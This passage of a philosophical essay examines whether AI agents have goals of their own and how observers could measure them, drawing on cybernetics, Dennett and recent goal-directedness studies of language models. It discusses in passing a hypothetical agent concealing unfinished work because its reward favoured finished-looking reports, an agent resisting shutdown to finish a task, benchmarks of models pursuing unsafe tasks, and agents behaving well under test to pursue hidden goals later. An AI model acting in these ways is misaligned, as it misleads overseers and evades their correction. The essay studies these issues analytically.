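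The reply is right about the payroll agent, but its argument depends on what makes a norm external. If a norm is external whenever someone else supplied it, many human ambitions are external too, since people often get them from parents and teachers. The argument works better if a norm is external when violating it doesn't affect the system's existence. A company could make an agent's survival depend on its success by deleting any agent that performs badly, but that dependence would exist only because the company had decided to create it.

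Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, instead classifies agents by whether they act under a *mandate*, a revocable authorisation to act on someone's behalf. In this account, an agent with a mandate is delegated and one without is autonomous, regardless of who owns it or where its goals came from. For example, a coding agent that completes a task for a developer is delegated, while a program that learns a game by playing itself is autonomous.

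Ferreira's account helps us decide who must answer for what an agent does, but it doesn't settle whose goal the agent is pursuing. Suppose the company revokes the payroll agent's mandate at noon, but nobody stops the agent and it keeps editing. On Ferreira's account, it has become autonomous. Yet nothing inside the machine has changed, and it is still trying to do what it was trying to do before. An employee, meanwhile, can act under a mandate and still have goals of her own.

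Ferreira also points out that feedback can guide a machine toward a target but does not select the target. Suppose a personal assistant notices an urgent warning from its user's workplace, a burst of family messages about a school event, and signs that the user has not moved for hours. Something other than feedback has to determine which of these matters most and whether to interrupt the user at all. This question did not arise in the 1943 paper, because a torpedo has only one thing to do.

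### What the five views imply

On the cybernetic view, the payroll agent has a purpose if test results correct its edits, and its goal is whatever the corrections bring it closer to, regardless of who typed the instruction. Engineers could check this by giving the agent false results. If they report that a slow version is already twice as fast and the agent stops trying to speed it up, the reports control what it does. Wang and colleagues describe agents that would fail this check because of *feedback blindness*, which means that they receive news of a failed test and then produce the same plan again. Even if the plan was a good one, such an agent resembles the shell that flies on to where the ship would have been.

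Sommerhoff, Braithwaite and Nagel would look at what the agent still achieves when circumstances vary. The engineers could take away one of its tools, start it from a worse version of the program or damage its code halfway through. If it still ends with a fast program that pays everyone correctly, then that is its goal on their accounts. If it instead keeps ending with a program that passes every test but underpays the night shift, that would be evidence that its goal was to pass the tests. The same would apply to an agent that had come together by accident, so on this view, too, an agent can have a goal that is nobody else's. The company's instruction is only a guide to which goal to look for first.

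Taylor's account requires the agent to want a faster program and to believe that its edits will produce one. The belief is easier to find than it was in the torpedo. If the agent has recorded that one file calculates overtime, that record can affect which lines it edits, what it tells a programmer who asks, and whether it warns her before she deletes the file. The evidence for a belief would be weaker if engineers could change what the agent says about overtime without affecting how it edits the code, since its words and actions would then depend on different states.

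The desire is more doubtful. The instruction acts partly like a desire, because the agent looks for ways to fulfil it, but the company can replace it with one new sentence. People also drop errands when someone tells them to, though they usually have other wishes that explain why they listened. On Taylor's view, there would be more reason to credit the agent with desires if it showed stable preferences that no instruction mentioned, and gave up other things to satisfy them. If the agent does want the program to be faster, the goal is its own as well as the company's, just as someone who posts a letter for a friend has a purpose in walking to the postbox, although the friend supplied it.

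Jonas would deny all this because, as he said of the torpedo without its pilot, the machine serves a purpose but has none of its own. The payroll agent has no needs, and finishing tasks more reliably would not give it any. Nor would trying to prevent someone from switching it off, which an agent might do simply because it can't finish the payroll program once it is off. A harder case would be an agent that earned money and used it to rent the computers it ran on. Its activity would then sustain it, much as the recharging tortoises sustained themselves, but people would still make and repair the hardware. Those who define life's purposes by closure would change their verdict only for a system whose parts rebuilt one another through its own activity.

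On the selection view, the agent's goal depends on what training rewarded, since training can work as a kind of selection. This view can still apply even though no developer trained the agent on this company's payroll. The philosopher Ruth Millikan gave the example of a chameleon, whose skin can match a background that none of its ancestors met. Selection favoured a mechanism for matching backgrounds, and that mechanism and the present background together determine what colour the skin is supposed to be. Similarly, if training favoured following instructions, the company's instruction determines what the agent is supposed to do now.

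But training may have favoured something else. Developers often train a second model to predict which answers people will prefer, and then reward the first model for answers that score well. Wang and colleagues argue that the agent can improve only to the extent that the second model captures the real task, so Wiener's warning applies to the reward too. If people preferred reports that looked finished, then an agent that conceals an unfinished part of the payroll program is doing what selection favoured, against the wishes of both the developer and the company. To test whether the reward led to the concealment, the developer could train two copies of the model, rewarding one for reports that look finished and the other for work that a checker has confirmed. If only the copy rewarded for finished-looking reports conceals unfinished work, the reward explains the concealment, and on the selection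 view a finished-looking report would be that copy's goal.

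## Can an observer establish which goal a system has?

The engineers who test the payroll agent have to decide which goals to test for. If they don't suspect that it is trying to produce reports that look finished, they won't train the two copies that could confirm it. The agent may have this goal whether or not anyone thinks of it, in which case the difficulty is only practical. Or the goal may be partly a way for observers to describe the agent that suits what they want to know.

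The 1943 paper partly supports both views, since it defined purposeful behaviour by how an observer may interpret it but called the purpose of a voluntary act a physiological fact. Gaian Systems' *CCI 2.1. Organism and Artifact* argues that even this fact is "constructed by a behavioral deduction". That seems right about other people's purposes but not about our own, for the reason Taylor gave.

### Putting the observer into the description

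The second-order cybernetics of Mead and von Foerster includes the observer in what it describes. Von Foerster called the older work the cybernetics of observed systems and the new work the cybernetics of observing systems. In the older approach, an engineer describes a thermostat without including himself. A second-order description also covers the person who decided where the system ends, what to measure and what counts as its target.

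The goal an observer finds can depend on where he draws the system's boundary. If the system consists of the thermostat, the heater and the room, it keeps the room at 20°C. If it also includes the householder, who turns the dial down when a large bill arrives, the target temperature is one of the things the system adjusts to balance comfort against cost. Neither boundary is mistaken. Von Foerster, borrowing from Pask, said that an observer can enter a description by stipulating the system's purpose or by stipulating his own. An engineer does the first when he says that the thermostat is for keeping the room at 20°C, and the second when he adds that he wants to know why the bill is so high.

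Observers still can't say whatever they like about a system's goal. Once the engineer has chosen the smaller system, whether the room returns to 20°C after someone opens a window doesn't depend on him. The stronger claim, that purposes exist only in observers' descriptions, also has trouble explaining the observers' own purposes. If it were true, the engineer's purpose in describing the thermostat would exist only in a further description, and whoever gave that description would have a purpose too.

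### The intentional stance

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the observer a large role without making goals arbitrary. He distinguished three ways to predict a chess computer. From the *physical stance*, you work out what its circuits will do. From the *design stance*, you follow its program, assuming the computer works as its programmers intended. From the *intentional stance*, you assume it wants to win and knows where the pieces are, then look for its best move. Human opponents use the intentional stance because the other two would take far too long.

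People also take this stance towards animals. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a bear that hibernates as if it believed that cold weather makes food scarce. Someone who describes the bear this way can anticipate how bears might behave as the climate changes.

Philosophers disagree about what it proves when we successfully predict a system's behavior by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats this method, the intentional stance, as a practical strategy that implies nothing about what the system is really like. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) argues that if ascribing agency to a system is useful, and perhaps the only way to explain it, that is good evidence that the agency is real. Dennett's own position was closer to the second. He held that having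 beliefs and desires is just being reliably predictable in this way, but also that the patterns behind the predictions exist whether or not anyone notices them.

You can predict a thermostat by supposing that it wants the room at 20°C, but a short physical description works just as well. A chess computer has no short physical description, so supposing that it wants to win helps much more in predicting its moves.

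Different sets of beliefs and goals can predict the same behaviour. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) accepts that there may be no fact about which set a system has. It adds that the problem is worse for language models than for animals. If a dog scratches at a cupboard, we can be fairly sure it wants food, so we infer that it believes there is food inside. If a language model gives a user a false answer, it may have been trying to inform him and got the facts wrong, or it may have known the facts and been trying to please him. We are unsure of both the goal and the belief, so we can't use one to work out the other.

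### Scoring a goal by how well it predicts

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) quantify Dennett's idea in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. They measure how much better you can predict a system's choices by assuming it pursues a given goal than by assuming it chooses at random.

Suppose a mouse stands between two paths, and an experimenter tosses a coin to decide which one has cheese at the end. The hypothesis that the mouse wants cheese does not say how good it is at getting cheese. MacDermott and colleagues therefore allow any level of success, and assume that the mouse is otherwise as random as that level permits. If the mouse takes the cheese path in a share *p* of trials, and the hypothesis gives that path a probability *q*, then:

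score = *p* ln *q* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*) − ln ½

The first two terms give the average logarithm of the probability of the mouse's choices under the hypothesis. The last term subtracts the same average for a coin toss, which is −0.693. The score uses the *q* that predicts best, which here is always *q* = *p*. For a mouse that takes the cheese path three times in four, the first two terms come to 0.75 × ln 0.75 + 0.25 × ln 0.25 = −0.562, so the score is 0.131. The unit is the *nat*, a unit of information like the bit but based on natural logarithms instead of logarithms to base 2.

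| Mouse takes the cheese path | Average log probability | Score (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 0 | 0.693 |
| Three times in four | −0.562 | 0.131 |
| Half the time | −0.693 | 0 |
| Never | 0 | 0.693 |

In the last row, a mouse that never takes the cheese path scores as high as one that always does. This looks wrong, but MacDermott and colleagues defend it because neither result is likely to be an accident. They suggest optionally making the score negative when a system does worse than chance.

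The test needs the coin toss because, if the cheese were always on the left, a mouse that just preferred going left would score 0.693 for wanting cheese. When the cheese changes sides at random, the same mouse finds it half the time and scores 0.

The general formula adds up the gain from each choice in a series, so a longer task allows a higher score. When observers do not know the goal, they can try a family of goals and keep the best score. This could make anything look purposeful, since a mouse that follows a fixed route perfectly achieves the goal of making those movements. To avoid this, observers score only chosen effects of the behaviour, such as where the mouse ends up. For the same reason, MacDermott and colleagues say that scoring a language model on the text it produces would not be very informative.

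Another test of the measure used a simulated agent that crosses a grid beside a cliff. As the rewarded area grew from one square to as many as four, the agent's score for the actual reward fell, because success at an easier task is weaker evidence of a goal. The score for the best-fitting goal stayed high, because the agent always went to the nearest rewarded square, as though reaching that square were its only goal. An observer who did not know the reward would have inferred a narrower goal than the one the agent's policy was designed to achieve.

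The measure doesn't solve the equilibrium problem either. Suppose you push a marble up the left or right side of a bowl at random and treat the direction it rolls as its choice. It always rolls back towards the middle, so it scores 0.693 for the goal of being there. Dennett could reply that physics predicts the marble equally well, but MacDermott and colleagues compare the goal-based prediction only with chance. They mention an earlier method by Laurent Orseau and two colleagues that is closer to Dennett's idea, since it tests whether a system is better described as an agent or as a device.

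### Unwilling or unable?

A mouse with a blocked nose may badly want cheese and still choose the wrong path half the time. MacDermott and colleagues' measure would give it a score of 0. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate wanting from skill by comparing what a model achieves with what it could have achieved:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result)

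A score of 1 means that the model made full use of its abilities, even if they are poor. For example, a model might build towers averaging 16.2 cm, when random choices would give 15 cm and a model with its skill at measuring should reach 16.8 cm. Its score would be (16.2 − 15)/(16.8 − 15), or about 0.67.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in the spring of 2025. The models gave commands to a simulated world of three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. There were four main tasks:

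- In *Information Gathering*, the model builds the highest tower it can from two blocks. It can measure a block as often as it likes, but each reading has a typical error of 10% of the block's height.
- In *Cognitive Effort*, it knows the heights and has to divide all the blocks into two towers as nearly equal as possible.
- In *Plan and Execute*, it must also build the two towers. One action in five turns into a random one, and a fifth of the replies from the simulated world include a distracting passage from Wikipedia.
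- The *Combined* task is the same except that the model has to measure the blocks first.

Everitt and colleagues tested what each model could do by giving it the parts of these tasks separately, such as estimating the height of one block. They ran each task and each part 30 times for each number of blocks, then simulated the result the model would get if it combined the parts using its full ability.

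Most models fell short of 1 on some tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest, close to 1 on every task. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. For an 8 cm block, one reading is typically off by 0.8 cm and the average of four by 0.4 cm, so skipping measurements makes the estimate less accurate. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each one once. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its performance, but not to its full ability.

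The models ranked roughly the same across the four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something about the model and not just the task. It is less clear that the score reflects willingness. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained the models to give short answers and finish quickly. A model that stops measuring early might be putting full effort into finishing quickly, but the test measures only pursuit of the goal in the instructions.

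Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in newer models but explained it differently. In *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, they selected questions that a model had answered correctly in all three attempts, then put several into one prompt. With ten difficult science questions, Claude Opus 5's accuracy fell by about 7 percentage points. In the open models, the reasoning spent on each question was typically proportional to the number of questions raised to the power −0.54, so each of ten questions would get about 29% of the reasoning it would get alone. Li and colleagues conclude that models ration their thinking badly. Rationing effort well is arguably an ability, and if so, some of what Everitt and colleagues count as unwillingness is a lack of skill.

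*Just Do It!?* (2025) tests for nearly the opposite fault, *blind goal-directedness*, which means pursuing a task on a computer whether or not it is feasible or safe. The models it tested intended to do this in 80.8% of cases on average. Claude Opus 4 had the lowest rate, at 63.3%, and GPT-5 was among the models at 84.4% or more. A model could show both faults by taking too few measurements in one task and pursuing an unsafe plan in another.

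*Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a test by Chiappetta and Mahari that grades a system's purpose in levels. At level 0 the system only reacts and has no representation of a goal. At level 1 it can restate a goal, but people can easily redirect it. Behaviour alone cannot establish that a system has no representation of a goal, because the two amplifier boxes also behaved alike, though only one had feedback. A low grade can also mislead because an agent that drops its task whenever someone objects may be firmly pursuing a different goal, such as pleasing whoever wrote to it last.

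### Looking for goals inside the model

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, train classifiers to recognise goal-directedness. A rule for action can be produced by choosing a goal at random and working out how to reach it, or by choosing the actions at random. Xu and Rivera measure a rule's goal-directedness as the ratio of its probability under the first method to its probability under the second. If there are equal numbers of both kinds of rule and a classifier gives one an 80% chance of having come from a goal, the ratio is 0.8/0.2, or 4. In artificial worlds with ten states, the best clue was whether the rule ever made the agent stay where it was.

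Xu and Rivera compared *sparse* and *dense* training in language models. A sparse reward comes in only a few situations, like a coin at the end of a maze, so an agent has to look far ahead to earn it. They trained copies of Meta's language model Llama-2-7B on worked solutions to school mathematics problems. Some copies learned from every token (a word or part of one) of a solution, and others from a single token chosen at random. They then trained a classifier to tell the copies apart by their internal activity. On copies trained on a different set of problems, the classifier's sparsity ratings were highest for those trained on one token, lower for those trained on ten, and lowest for those trained on every token.

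The classifier had therefore learned something that carried over to new models. But predicting one random token is not much like planning a route to a distant coin, and the classifier may just have detected which models received less training signal. Even if it had detected goal-directedness, it would not have identified which goal a model had.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, a grid in text form and asked it to move to a goal square one step at a time. They trained a small network to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. This network identified about 70% of the squares correctly, and on average it placed both the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions.

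This helps explain some of the model's failures. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, an average of 57.9% were right on the reconstructed one. In making those moves, the model may have been heading for the goal's position on the reconstructed grid. The evidence is mixed, though, because the model's moves overall fitted the real grid better than the reconstruction.

The reconstruction also leaves out the model's goal, since a model instructed to avoid the goal square would need the same map. Altering the activity in a single layer of GPT-OSS-20B did not change its moves, so Arghal and colleagues had to alter every layer at once, either where the model reads the grid or just before it answers. Changing everything the model has computed about the grid is close to showing it a different grid, so the experiment does not identify a part that holds the goal.

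### The case against objective measurement

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that no measure of this kind is objective. On their view, a score describes how well a system fits a model somebody chose, not a property of the system. They illustrate this with several variations on the mouse example.

In the first case, the cheese has been removed. Every path is now equally good for finding it, so a mouse that searches hard gets the same score as one that wanders. Scheffler's example of a cat at an empty mouse hole raises the same problem. MacDermott and colleagues can answer that their score measures evidence of a goal, and that a lack of evidence doesn't mean the mouse lacks the goal. An experimenter can put the cheese back and see what the mouse does.

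Then they replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. Here too, an observer cannot distinguish trying to reach the end from moving at random. Jonas's remark that death would be the goal of life also depends on an end that arrives whatever one does. The remedy is to add a path that avoids the black hole, because if the mouse takes that path whenever it can, the black hole was not its goal.

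The next objection is that the same behaviour can fit broader or narrower descriptions of a goal. The mouse may want this piece of cheese or any piece, may want to eat it now or keep it for later, or may only want to stop being hungry. Rajcic and Søgaard argue more generally that if a list of conditions describes one goal, adding a condition describes another, and it is hard to say which of the two a system has. Scheffler had already made this objection about the mouse, the bird and the bowl of cream. A defender can test between any two descriptions that predict different behaviour, but there will always be more descriptions than tests.

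The last case, which is new to the dispute, has two mice looking for cheese on the same grid, each able to see what the other does. If one walks away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. What each should do depends on what the other will do, so the influences run in a circle. MacDermott and colleagues use diagrams that do not allow such circles. Other methods can handle them, but the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

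This is a serious practical problem, since AI agents increasingly deal with people and one another. But it doesn't show that the mice have no definite goals, and Rajcic and Søgaard themselves write that "absence of measurement isn't evidence of absence". An experimenter could also remove the circle by replacing one mouse with a mechanical one on a fixed schedule, and then study the remaining mouse.

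They also object to internal measures. Two systems can pursue the same goal by different internal means, so a classifier trained on one may not work on the other. Part of a goal may also lie outside the system. For example, a mouse might look for cheese while registering only that it is after something yellow.

To test whether a network's goal can be detected from its weights, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and used a classifier to predict which task each network had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They admit that the type of classifier may be to blame, but think the deeper reason is that networks do not encode goals directly. The experiment is weak support for that conclusion, because the networks only sort points into two groups and, on Butlin's account, have a function but no goal. Xu and Rivera's classifiers,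 by contrast, read a model's activity while it works, not its stored weights.

The general conclusion seems too strong as well. Somebody has to choose the goal, the paths and the comparison with chance, but the speed of a train also depends on a choice. A train can be moving at 100 miles an hour relative to the track and zero relative to a passenger, and nobody concludes that speed is in the eye of the beholder. Once observers have agreed on the cheese as the goal and on the two paths, a mouse that is right three times in four scores 0.131 whoever does the calculation. Rajcic and Søgaard do establish that such a score applies to a candidate goal that someone has named, and that a high score doesn't make it the only goal that fits.

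One proposal is to watch how agents behave in realistic simulations, without first deciding what their goals are. This would reveal harmful behaviour that nobody had thought to test for. However, an agent with an unwanted goal might behave well in the simulation because doing so helps it reach that goal later. Anyone who worries about this is already attributing a goal to the agent.

### Experiments that separate rival goals

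An observer can distinguish between possible goals only in situations where they would lead to different behaviour. Suppose a mouse goes left, where it has always found yellow cheese. It might want cheese, want yellow things, or have a habit of going left. An experimenter could use white cheese and yellow wax to tell these explanations apart.

| On the left | On the right | If it wants cheese | If it wants yellow things | If it has a habit |
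|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow cheese | Nothing | left | left | left |
| Nothing | Yellow cheese | right | right | left |
| Yellow wax | White cheese | right | left | left |
| White cheese | Yellow wax | left | right | left |

The first row is all that the mouse's past behaviour provides, and it fits every hypothesis.

If the mouse goes to the wax, the experimenter still has to decide whether it wanted something yellow or mistook the wax for cheese. If it bites the wax and from then on goes to the white cheese, yellow was probably only a sign of food. If it keeps carrying off pieces of wax, yellow was probably what it wanted. Psychologists also use *devaluation*, in which they make a reward less attractive and see whether the behaviour changes. For example, a mouse that has eaten its fill of cheese but still runs to the cheese path is probably acting from habit.

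Arghal and colleagues tested whether GPT-OSS-20B would pick up a key it didn't need. When the model needed the key to open a door on the way to the goal square, it collected the key and reached the goal in every run. After the researchers removed the door, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. When two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. The researchers suggest that the model had learned from games to associate keys with progress, and that this association competed with its instructions.

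The experiment gives good evidence that the instruction was not the only thing guiding the model, but it doesn't establish that the model wanted keys. The model might have believed that the key would be useful, in which case collecting it served the original goal. Experimenters could distinguish these explanations by making it take a few extra steps to pick up a key and telling the model plainly that no door exists. A model that had collected the key only in case it was useful should then leave it alone.

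Arghal and colleagues report that experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal if the agent sees everything, chooses perfectly and generalises perfectly to new surroundings, and if the experimenter can design those surroundings. They doubt that language models meet these conditions.

Even an observer who knows a system's goal may be unable to predict what it will do. Bellot and colleagues imagine a medical AI that chooses between two treatments and always aims for the best average outcome, on a scale from 0 to 1. It has learned exactly how each treatment works for its usual patients, whose blood pressure affects the outcome. Its owners then want to use it for patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at one level. Bellot and colleagues construct two sets of beliefs that the AI could hold. Both fit everything it has done and seen, but they favour opposite treatments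 for the new patients. From the records alone, an observer can conclude only that the AI expects the second treatment's advantage over the first to be somewhere between −0.4 and +0.8.

The records don't rule out either treatment as this AI's choice, though in other cases they are enough to rule one out, particularly when the new condition was already common among the old patients. The owners could find out which treatment it would choose by letting it decide for a few of the new patients under a doctor's supervision, but then they would be observing the behaviour they had hoped to predict.
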